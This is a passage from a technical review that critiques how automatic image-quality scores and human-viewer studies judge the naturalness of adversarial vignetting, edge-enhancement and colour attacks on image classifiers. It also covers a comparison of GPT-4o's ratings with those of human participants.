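MMD doesn't depend on which altered image belongs to which original. If an attack turned a dark picture into an exact copy of a bright one and vice versa, the MMD would be zero even though both pictures had changed completely. The value also varies with the kernel and with whether it compares pixels or network activations. Huang and colleagues don't report either choice.

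### Scores computed from one image

BRISQUE, NIQE and PIQE need no original. They start by comparing each pixel's brightness I with its surroundings:

n = (I − μ) / (σ + 1)

where μ is the average brightness in a small window around the pixel and σ is the spread. In undistorted photographs the values of n follow a fairly predictable bell-shaped curve, and blur, noise and compression change its shape.

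BRISQUE and NIQE describe that curve with the same features, according to *Train and Use No-Reference Quality Assessment Model*, a guide from MathWorks, which makes MATLAB. To compute these features, the code of BasicSR, an open-source image-restoration toolbox, multiplies each n by its neighbour in each of four directions and summarises each set of products with four numbers, which gives 16 features. Two more describe n itself. The code computes all 18 at full size and again at half size, for a total of 36.

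BRISQUE feeds these features into a model that predicts viewers' ratings. The model was trained on pictures with known faults, such as compression, blur and noise. MathWorks states that the score is valid only if the picture has at least one of the faults in the training set. Its examples don't include vignettes, colour shifts or bent lightness curves. Scores usually lie between 0 and 100, and lower is better.

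NIQE uses no ratings. It computes the features for separate blocks of the picture, then measures how far their average m₁ and covariance C₁ (how the features vary together) are from the values m₂ and C₂ for a set of good photographs:

NIQE = √[(m₁ − m₂)ᵀ · ((C₁ + C₂)/2)⁻¹ · (m₁ − m₂)]

With a single feature, NIQE is the difference between the two averages divided by a typical spread. If the averages are 3 and 2 and the variances 0.3 and 0.2, NIQE is √(1/0.25) = 2. A score of 0 means a perfect match. The score depends heavily on which good photographs are used for comparison, according to Data Quality Metrics' *Naturalness Image Quality Evaluator*.

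PIQE scores an image without a trained model. It divides the picture into small blocks, leaves out the smooth ones and checks the rest for noise and for unusually flat stretches along a block's edge, which compression and blur can cause. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the average amount of distortion in the textured blocks. Faults in a clear sky may not count, because those blocks are smooth.

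All three scores depend almost entirely on brightness, so a purple river can score as well as a blue one. They also largely cancel out a smooth vignette. For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 110 in a window with an average of 100 and a spread of 9, the number that goes into the score is n = (110 − 100)/(9 + 1) = 1. If a vignette halves the brightness there, the three values become 55, 50 and 4.5, and n falls only to 5/5.5 = 0.91.

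### How the ranking changes in the ALA paper

Huang and colleagues scored the images that each attack produced against ResNet50. Lower scores are better in every column, and the first three rows are noise attacks.

| Attack | LPIPS | PIQE | NIQE | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.005 | 8.1 | 47.5 | 0.044 |
| CW | 0.005 | 10.4 | 47.8 | not reported |
| Momentum attack | 0.051 | 4.3 | 30.4 | not reported |
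| FilterFool | 0.111 | 16.4 | 39.7 | 0.690 |
| ALA | 0.124 | 10.4 | 28.6 | 0.063 |
| EdgeFool | 0.127 | 12.2 | 38.7 | 0.075 |
| ColorFool | 0.208 | 13.4 | 44.6 | 0.110 |
| ACE | 0.297 | 12.8 | 41.6 | 0.298 |

Among the five appearance attacks, only ALA and EdgeFool rank fairly consistently across the scores. ALA is first or second on every score, and EdgeFool is second or third. FilterFool has the best LPIPS but the worst PIQE and MMD. ColorFool is third on MMD and last on NIQE, while ACE is third on PIQE and last on LPIPS.

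FilterFool's results are hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues don't say which filter they imitated. If it was gamma correction, the pictures all became brighter or all became darker. That shared shift could produce a large MMD even if each picture's LPIPS stayed low. In that case, we couldn't learn anything about edge enhancement from the scores.

Across the four object classifiers and three scene classifiers that Huang and colleagues tested, ALA has the best PIQE of the appearance attacks every time, but FilterFool has a lower LPIPS than ALA in six of the seven cases. This conflicts with their statement that ALA has the best LPIPS and PIQE "in almost all cases". The size of ALA's lead on PIQE depends on the pictures. With ResNet50 on scenes, ALA scores 11.19, barely better than ACE's 11.23, and EdgeFool drops to fourth with 13.04.

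Huang and colleagues present ALA's MMD of 0.063 as strong evidence of naturalness because it is close to PGD's 0.044. But PGD's score is surprisingly high. PGD changes no pixel value by more than 2 levels, so comparing pixels with an ordinary kernel should give almost zero. The MMD may therefore have been computed from network activations, which PGD is designed to disturb. If so, PGD's score is a poor guide to the MMD of a natural set of images.

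### Similarity to a filter and predicted ratings

The EdgeFool paper reports no automatic quality score. In the FilterFool paper, Shamsabadi and colleagues use SSIM, a similarity index that is also part of FilterFool's training loss. Across all four filters, FilterFool's images average 0.97 to 0.99 when compared with the plainly filtered ones. A high score here only means that an image closely matches the filtered version, which may itself look overdone. Compared with the originals, log transformation scores 0.97 and the noise attack BIM scores 0.95, so an image with a visible change of tone can score closer to the original than one with faint noise.

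Two papers on colour attacks use NIMA, a network trained on people's ratings of photographs to predict the average rating of a new one. Higher scores are better. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues give one score per attack, and Yuan and colleagues give two, from versions of NIMA trained on different image collections. The first column below covers ImageNet pictures altered to attack ResNet50.

| Images | NIMA, ColorFool paper | NIMA "technical", NCF paper | NIMA "aesthetics", NCF paper |
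|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.23 | 5.033 | 4.457 |
| ColorFool | 5.24 | 4.918 | 4.439 |
| ColorFool without protected regions | 5.24 | not tested | not tested |
| SemanticAdv | 4.80 | 4.924 | 4.326 |
| ACE | not tested | 5.008 | 4.328 |
| cAdv | not tested | 4.718 | 4.220 |
| NCF | not tested | 4.939 | 4.360 |
| BIM (noise) | 4.88 | not tested | not tested |

The labels "technical" and "aesthetics" are probably swapped, because the "aesthetics" version was trained on TID2013, a dataset of distorted images. ACE scores better than ColorFool on one version and worse on the other.

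NIMA scores are weak evidence about odd colours, the main fault of these attacks. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that ColorFool doesn't reduce perceived quality, but the version that recolours faces and skies freely gets the same score, even though they describe its colours as unrealistic. SemanticAdv, which shifts the hue of the whole picture, scores well below unaltered images on ImageNet but slightly above them on scenes (5.05 against 5.02) and on CIFAR10 (5.01 against 4.91). NCF loses only about 0.1 points on either version of NIMA, although viewers in Fazlija and colleagues' study found its images the most obviously modified of six attacks.

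### AVA's scores

The *AVA* paper gives BRISQUE and NIQE for three collections of images. These are the results against ResNet50, with lower scores better.

| Attack | NIPS 2017, BRISQUE | NIPS 2017, NIQE | CIFAR10, BRISQUE | CIFAR10, NIQE | Tiny ImageNet, BRISQUE | Tiny ImageNet, NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW (noise) | 17.49 | 48.36 | 41.43 | 41.36 | 34.94 | 56.24 |
| Momentum attack (noise) | 20.93 | 39.42 | 41.86 | 42.04 | 34.58 | 55.99 |
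| cAdv | 18.44 | 51.48 | 41.42 | 40.78 | 34.61 | 56.51 |
| AVA, lens formula | 19.78 | 48.33 | 40.54 | 40.28 | 34.06 | 55.53 |
| AVA, free mask | 21.33 | 46.92 | 33.56 | 38.05 | 29.33 | 51.98 |

The free mask has the best scores on CIFAR10 and Tiny ImageNet, in line with Tian and colleagues' claim that it gives better image quality than noise attacks. On the NIPS 2017 photographs, the only full-sized pictures in the test, its BRISQUE score is the worst of the seven attacks against ResNet50 and EfficientNet, and the second worst against the other two networks. Tian and colleagues write that it has the lowest BRISQUE and NIQE for this case, at 11 and 37.04, but their table lists 21.33 and 46.92.

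The good scores on small images are suspicious. CW barely changes a picture, and cAdv changes its colours but keeps its lightness, so both should score about the same as the unaltered images. On CIFAR10, both have a BRISQUE of about 41.4, while the free mask scores 33.56. Lower scores are better, so this would mean that the attack improved the pictures. The tiny CIFAR10 images tend to look blurry when enlarged, so adding fine contrast might bring their statistics closer to those of a sharp photograph.

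The free mask's BRISQUE on CIFAR10 also improves as its success rate rises:

| Network | Success (%) | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 35.95 | 33.56 |
| DenseNet | 45.80 | 31.48 |
| EfficientNet | 74.15 | 28.29 |
| MobileNet | 84.66 | 24.82 |

A simple explanation is that the averages include failed attacks as unaltered pictures. If each failure scores 41.4, the successful images would average between about 20 and 24 on all four networks, a much narrower range than in the table. Tian and colleagues don't say how they handled failures. If they did count them this way, frequent failures would move an attack's average toward the originals' score, making the attack look better or worse than it should. The lens formula fails on more than 90% of CIFAR10 images against ResNet50, so its scores there would mostly come from pictures without a vignette.

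### Why a lower NIQE may mean more noise

Neither the *AVA* paper nor the ALA paper reports NIQE scores for unaltered images, but the scores for nearly unaltered ones give a good estimate. Images attacked with CW score 47.8 in one paper and 48.4 in the other, those attacked with PGD score 47.5, and those attacked with cAdv score slightly higher, at 51.5. An unaltered photograph should therefore score about 48 to 51.

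The scores in the two attack papers are roughly ten times as large as those from standard programs. In BasicSR, a test picture of a baboon scores 5.73, and MATLAB gives the same result to three decimal places. Three traffic-camera pictures in Data Quality Metrics score between 3.75 and 4.64, and one of the dark ones scores highest. Neither paper names its software, but the two teams probably used the same program, because three names appear on both author lists and their CW scores are nearly the same.

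Image size is another problem. BasicSR recommends non-overlapping blocks of 96 by 96 pixels. A 224-by-224 picture holds only four such blocks, too few for a reliable covariance of 36 features. The formula averages this covariance with that of the good photographs, so it still gives a score, and the shortage of blocks cannot explain scores ten times too high. CIFAR10 and Tiny ImageNet pictures, at 32 and 64 pixels wide, are smaller than a single block. Tian and colleagues must have enlarged them or used smaller blocks, but they don't say which. Their results also imply that CIFAR10 thumbnails, which score about 41, are more natural than full-sized photographs.

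One possible cause is the scale of the pixel values. BasicSR requires values from 0 to 255, while attack software usually works with values from 0 to 1. On the smaller scale, the 1 in the formula for n is far larger than the spread σ. The pixel with n = 1 in the earlier example would instead have an n of about 0.04, and the picture's statistics would be far from those of a normal photograph. Noise would raise the values of n in smooth areas and might bring the score back down. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on the papers' images.

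Whatever the cause, noise lowers the score on photographs, which counts as better quality. The momentum attack scores 30.4 in the ALA paper and 39.4 in the AVA paper, much better than nearly untouched pictures, though Huang and colleagues say a careful viewer can find its noise. On CIFAR10 and Tiny ImageNet, the same attack hardly changes NIQE.

PIQE scores in the ALA paper show the same effect, with 4.3 for the momentum attack and 8.1 to 10.4 for the two fainter noise attacks. Noise may break up the flat areas that PIQE penalizes while still being too weak to be penalized itself. Huang and colleagues say the noise attacks score well because tiny changes hardly affect PIQE, but that doesn't explain why the stronger noise scores best.

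This undermines ALA's clearest advantage. Its NIQE of 28.6 is about 19 points better than that of nearly unaltered photographs, and an attack can't make photographs that much more natural. The momentum attack has the closest score in the table. Even the mildest version of ALA, with an LPIPS of only 0.039, scores 25.6. Perhaps the many small bends in ALA's lightness curve add fine contrast that affects the score much as noise does. A NIQE close to that of the unaltered photographs would be better evidence of naturalness than a very low one, and by that standard ColorFool, at 44.6, would rank first.

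### The missing comparison between AVA and ALA

Huang and colleagues left AVA out of their tables, so their claim that vignetting lowers perceived quality remains untested. The two papers' own scores can't test it either, because they come from different images and share only one measure, NIQE. Compared with CW in the same paper, ALA scores 19 points lower on NIQE and AVA's free mask scores 1.4 points lower. ALA's larger difference is weak evidence that its images look more natural, because the momentum attack's noise also lowers NIQE by 17 points in the ALA paper.

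BRISQUE, NIQE and PIQE are poorly suited to testing the claim about vignetting because they largely cancel out smooth darkening. LPIPS would be more useful because it would at least measure how strongly AVA changes a picture, but Tian and colleagues don't report it. A fair comparison would run both attacks on the same photographs. It would also score the unaltered photographs, as well as copies with an ordinary vignette as strong as AVA's. The ordinary vignette would separate the effect of the dark corners from that of the irregular pattern.

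## What human viewers say

Among the papers on vignetting and edge enhancement, only the FilterFool paper reports a test with viewers. The AVA paper has none, and the EdgeFool paper leaves a formal test to future work. The most detailed evidence comes from SCOOTER, where viewers easily recognised that images from six other unrestricted attacks had been modified. SCOOTER didn't cover vignetting or edge enhancement, but its instructions would have required viewers to rate either effect as a modification if someone had added it in editing.

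### FilterFool's images beside ordinary filtered images

Shamsabadi and colleagues showed 33 people pairs of edited pictures with the unedited original. One picture in each pair came from FilterFool and the other from the ordinary filter it imitates. Each pair stayed on screen for seven seconds, and viewers then answered yes or no to the question "Are there any differences between these two filtered images?"

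For each of FilterFool's four filters, Shamsabadi and colleagues sorted the 3,000 FilterFool images into three groups by their similarity (SSIM) to the filtered versions, then picked five at random from each group for the test. The 60 pairs therefore included some of the poorer imitations. In 83.4% of the answers, viewers saw no difference.

Viewers therefore usually don't notice the adversarial part of FilterFool's change, even when the ordinary filtered picture is beside it. But they would also see no difference between two equally overdone pictures, so the result doesn't show whether either looked natural. The 83.4% is an average over all four filters. Edge enhancement may have done worse than the others, because FilterFool's images for nonlinear detail enhancement had a slightly lower SSIM with the filtered versions.

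Shamsabadi and colleagues don't mention any control pairs of identical pictures. People asked to look for differences sometimes report one that isn't there, so some of the 16.6% of "yes" answers may have been false alarms.

EdgeFool's images were not part of the test, and the result doesn't carry over to them, because EdgeFool's sharpening formula amplifies its adversarial changes.

### Which altered picture people would rather share

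Zhao and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare four colour attacks. Each worker saw an original photograph with two altered versions below it, imagined posting a picture on a site such as Facebook, and chose the version more acceptable for sharing. To make the comparison fair, they first tuned the attacks to have similar transfer rates. They used 222 photographs on which all four attacks had worked. For each photograph, they kept the answers of the ten workers who did best on control questions, which left 262 workers.

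The table shows how often, in per cent, viewers preferred the attack in the row to the attack in the column.

| Attack | ReColorAdv | cAdv | ColorFool | AdvCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | 55.7 | – | 74.0 | 68.0 |
| ReColorAdv | – | 44.3 | 69.7 | 67.1 |
| AdvCF | 32.9 | 32.0 | 60.1 | – |
| ColorFool | 30.3 | 26.0 | 39.9 | – |

cAdv won all three of its comparisons and ColorFool lost all three, despite the regions it protects from odd colours. ColorFool's good NIMA scores had given no sign of this weakness.

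Looking at individual pictures, Zhao and colleagues found that viewers preferred AdvCF to cAdv when AdvCF's colours suited the subject, but preferred cAdv, whose changes are confined to smaller areas, when AdvCF had given something an unnatural colour.

Viewers had to choose one of the two versions even if they would have posted neither. The table therefore ranks the attacks but doesn't show whether any produced an acceptable picture. In SCOOTER, where viewers rated pictures one at a time, cAdv's images came second to last.

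### How SCOOTER tested its viewers

Fazlija and colleagues developed SCOOTER because they found that most papers on unrestricted attacks either did not assess the images' appearance or relied on automatic scores. Several papers tested human viewers but usually lacked safeguards such as attention checks or a calculation of how many participants were needed.

The 346 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid online studies. They had to use a desktop computer and report that they were fluent in English and not colour-blind. They then went through three kinds of checks:

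- **Colour vision.** Participants had to read five test plates with coloured dots correctly. One plate contained no digit, and many people failed because they didn't choose "I don't see a digit".
- **Understanding.** After reading an explanation of what counts as modified, participants saw six pairs of pictures and had to find the modified one in at least five. Fazlija and colleagues had made these edits by hand in an online photo editor, so the pairs didn't favour any attack.
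- **Attention.** The main task contained three badly corrupted pictures and three pictures with a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Anyone who failed two of these six was excluded.

These checks removed many people. Of the 128 recruited for the experiment on SemanticAdv, 74 completed it without failing a check.

Each participant rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 images altered by a single attack, one at a time and in random order. The scale ran from −2 (definitely modified) through 0 (unsure) to +2 (definitely real). Participants generally didn't have the original for comparison.

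The understanding check might have selected people unusually good at spotting edits. Fazlija and colleagues tested this in the cAdv experiment by including seven people who had found only four of the six modified pictures. The average rating of cAdv's images rose only from −1.674 to −1.650, so the stricter rule made little difference.

### Testing whether two sets of images look alike

An ordinary significance test checks for evidence that two averages differ. If there is none, the altered and real images may look alike, or the attack may seem imperceptible only because the study had too few participants to detect the difference.

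SCOOTER uses an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the averages are close together. With

Δ = mean rating of real images − mean rating of altered images,

an attack passes only if the data rule out both Δ < −0.2 and Δ > 0.2, each at the 5% significance level. This amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for Δ lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

Suppose Δ is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. The interval runs from −0.03 to 0.13, and the attack passes the equivalence test. If a smaller study finds the same Δ with a standard error of 0.2, the interval runs from −0.28 to 0.38, and the attack fails. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either study.

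Because participants rated different random selections of images, Fazlija and colleagues analysed the ratings with a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for some raters being stricter than others and for some photographs looking odd to begin with.

The limit of 0.2 is strict, because the average falls that far if one rating in five drops by a single step, for example from "probably real" to "unsure". Fazlija and colleagues based the limit on how much the ratings of real photographs vary by chance. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments. The average rating of real photographs varied most in the SemanticAdv experiment, from 0.75 to 1.11 around a mean of 0.92.

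### None of the six attacks passed

The table lists the attacks by the difference between the two averages. SemanticAdv, cAdv and NCF change colours, and the other three use diffusion models.

| Attack | Participants | Altered images | Real images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 50 | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.106 |
| ACA | 50 | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.870 |
| SemanticAdv | 74 | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.984 |
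| DiffAttack | 50 | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.386 |
| cAdv | 61 | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.593 |
| NCF | 61 | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.716 |

Even AdvPP's difference is more than five times the 0.2 limit. For every attack, the test meant to rule out Δ > 0.2 gave a p-value of 1.000. These results show that viewers rated real images more than 0.2 higher, although failing an equivalence test doesn't normally prove that a difference exists. When a one-sided test gives a p-value this close to 1, the test in the opposite direction would give one close to 0.

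The ratings of real photographs depended on which altered images appeared among them. All six experiments used the same collection of 2,966 real photographs, but the photographs' average rating was 1.029 alongside NCF's images and 0.587 alongside AdvPP's. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that NCF's colours are so obvious that viewers can tell when a picture lacks them. With AdvPP and ACA, viewers were less sure of the real photographs too, and they spent over 8 seconds on each image instead of about 6. The difference between the average ratings of real and altered images is therefore a better basis for comparing attacks than the rating of the altered images alone.

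Fazlija and colleagues also describe how each attack's images typically look. SemanticAdv tends to add a subtle greyish tint, cAdv leaves distinct patches of colour, and NCF often colours the whole picture strongly. DiffAttack changes edges in the background and can leave textures too smooth or distort written text. ACA practically creates a new picture, with an abstract main object and little background detail. AdvPP subtly sharpens edges and deforms parts of the background.

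The ranking has a weakness because it compares the attacks on different sets of photographs. Each attack's images came only from photographs on which it had succeeded, about 240 for AdvPP, 420 for SemanticAdv and 2,730 for NCF. If the easiest photographs to attack need only slight changes, AdvPP and SemanticAdv had an advantage. Comparing ratings only for photographs on which all six attacks succeeded would remove this advantage but might leave few photographs.

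### Why the automatic scores reversed the ranking

Fazlija and colleagues also calculated seven automatic measures of how closely each attack's images resemble the collection of real photographs. In their table, an attack effectively scores from zero (worst) to five (best) on each measure, for a maximum of 35 points. The attacks that viewers found most obvious generally scored highest. In the table below, lower distances are better, and the number of images for each attack follows from its success rate.

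| Attack | Viewers' difference | Images, about | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.106 | 240 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 14 |
| ACA | 1.870 | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | 11 |
| SemanticAdv | 1.984 | 420 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 16 |
| DiffAttack | 2.386 | 1,340 | 696 | 0.408 | 17 |
| cAdv | 2.593 | 910 | 548 | 0.074 | 18 |
| NCF | 2.716 | 2,730 | 147 | 0.067 | 29 |

Fazlija and colleagues take this as a sign that automatic measures don't match human perception. One likely reason is that all seven measures use the activations of DINOv2, a network trained to represent what pictures contain. If an attack turns a green lizard red, the picture still contains a lizard in the same pose, so the activations may change little. ACA redraws the scene, which probably changes the activations more, even if the new picture looks less edited to a person.

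The number of images probably also matters. The Fréchet distance compares the averages and spreads of the activations in two collections, and it comes out too high when one collection is small. The collections also differ in subject. If an attack worked only on photographs of birds and barely changed them, its images would still be far from a collection that includes cars and furniture. NCF has the most images and by far the lowest Fréchet distance, while AdvPP has the fewest images and the highest distance. NCF's low distance may therefore be partly due to how often its attacks succeed.

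The kernel distance, a form of maximum mean discrepancy, is less sensitive to the number of images, and its ranking isn't the reverse of the viewers' ranking. It puts SemanticAdv first and AdvPP second, while viewers put AdvPP first and SemanticAdv third. It still doesn't predict the ratings well, because it puts DiffAttack last, while viewers found both cAdv and NCF more obvious than DiffAttack. A fairer calculation would compare each attack's images only with their own originals.

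The reversal may not apply to the scores in the AVA and ALA papers. LPIPS, BRISQUE, NIQE and PIQE score images one by one, so the number of successful attacks affects them differently. Fazlija and colleagues didn't compare any of these four scores with their viewers' ratings.

### GPT-4o as a substitute for viewers

Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate all the images, using the same scale as the human participants and nearly the same instructions. At the prices they used, rating about 3,000 images would cost $4.90, compared with about £215 for a study with people. GPT-4o's ratings of real photographs were much more confident than the participants' ratings, with an average of 1.81. The table compares the difference between ratings of real and altered images for GPT-4o and the participants.

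| Attack | Viewers' difference | GPT-4o's difference |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 1.31 |
| ACA | 1.87 | 2.44 |
| SemanticAdv | 1.98 | 2.71 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 3.32 |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 3.22 |
| NCF | 2.72 | 3.31 |

GPT-4o ranks the attacks in the same order as human viewers do, apart from DiffAttack. They agree more closely than GPT-4o's low detection rate for AdvPP suggests. GPT-4o gave AdvPP's images an average rating of 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, so it failed to detect most of them individually. But it gave real photographs an average of 1.81, a gap as clear as the one in viewers' ratings. Researchers who use GPT-4o to check a new attack should therefore compare its average ratings of altered and unaltered images instead of counting how many altered images it labels as modified.

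Six attacks are too few to show that this would work for other kinds of change. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may judge images differently. GPT-4o and the participants also received the same definition of a modified image, so its answers can't show how people would react under a different definition.

### What the ratings mean for vignettes and sharpened edges

SCOOTER's instructions defined a modified image as one "edited in any form", with Instagram and Snapchat filters as examples. They also told participants to rate pictures with "unusually sharp edges and lines" as modified, and showed a photograph beside a sharpened copy. A participant following these instructions would have marked EdgeFool's images as modified whenever they noticed the sharpening, even if it looked like ordinary retouching.

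Vignettes would have been harder to rate. The instructions don't mention them and describe a picture that seems to come straight out of a camera as probably unmodified. A vignette can come from the lens or be added in an editing program, and viewers can't always tell which, so their ratings would depend partly on whether they associate dark corners with cameras or with filters.

SCOOTER's real photographs contained no visible edits, so it tests whether altered images pass as unedited photographs. The usual argument for vignetting and edge enhancement, however, is that viewers won't find the edit suspicious. Testing that claim requires a third group of images with ordinary vignettes or sharpening of similar strength, which SCOOTER did not include. If viewers rated the attack's images about the same as these, it would show that the adversarial part of the edit does not make it more suspicious.

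The study also made viewers more alert than usual. Participants were recruited with the question "How good are you at detecting modified images?" and could climb a leaderboard by giving more correct ratings. Each person also saw 50 images from the same attack, enough to learn that cAdv leaves patches of colour or that NCF tints the whole picture. Someone who sees a single altered photograph online has had no such practice and usually has no reason to look for edits.

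The noise-trained target network may also have made the alterations more obvious, because an attack may have to change a picture more strongly before the label changes. Fazlija and colleagues note that the typical effects of the three colour attacks are weaker in the example pictures from the attacks' own papers. They suggest two possible reasons: the robust network and a favourable choice of examples in those papers. AVA, EdgeFool and ALA attacked undefended networks, so their images may need milder changes than the ones SCOOTER's viewers saw.

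AdvPP offers weak evidence that people may not notice subtle sharpening. Viewers found it the least obvious attack, and it is also the one that subtly sharpens edges. However, it deforms the background too, and its ratings come from few photographs. The evidence also may not apply to EdgeFool, because its formula multiplies small details by more than three, which is not a subtle change.

The participants had a median age of 29 and South Africans were the largest national group, so they were not a cross-section of the public. They used their own screens, and a dark corner or a faint halo may be easier to see on some screens than on others. Dim displays could matter more for vignettes than for the strong colour changes in this study.

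### Viewer tests of relit faces

In some recent tests, viewers judged something other than editing. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) used viewers to check that the original subject was still the main content of a picture after their attack had added a second object. A test of altered lighting in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* is more relevant to how vignetting and lightness changes look. The attack, called AIR, relights a portrait and adds faint noise so that face-swapping software can't copy the person's identity. In the test, 72 participants rated how noticeable each image's faults were, from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of ratings that were 4 or 5 and the largest change the noise could make to a pixel value.

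| Images | Noise limit (levels of 255) | Ratings of 4 or 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original portraits | none | 7.4 |
| AIR (relighting and noise) | about 5 | 34.5 |
| CMUA (noise) | about 13 | 61.1 |
| Disrupt Attack (noise) | about 13 | 74.1 |

Viewers gave a high fault rating to AIR's portraits almost five times as often as to the originals, although the paper describes AIR's effect on image quality as minimal. AIR did better than the two noise attacks, but this may be because its noise was less than half as strong. Viewers didn't rate portraits with changed lighting and no noise, so the results don't support the paper's statement that viewers generally accept changed lighting.

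The automatic score CLIP-IQA gave the same ranking of the three attacks as the viewers did. Total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, was worse for CMUA than for Disrupt Attack, but viewers found more faults in Disrupt Attack's images. An automatic score can match viewers' judgments on a particular set of images, but confirming the match requires a test with viewers.
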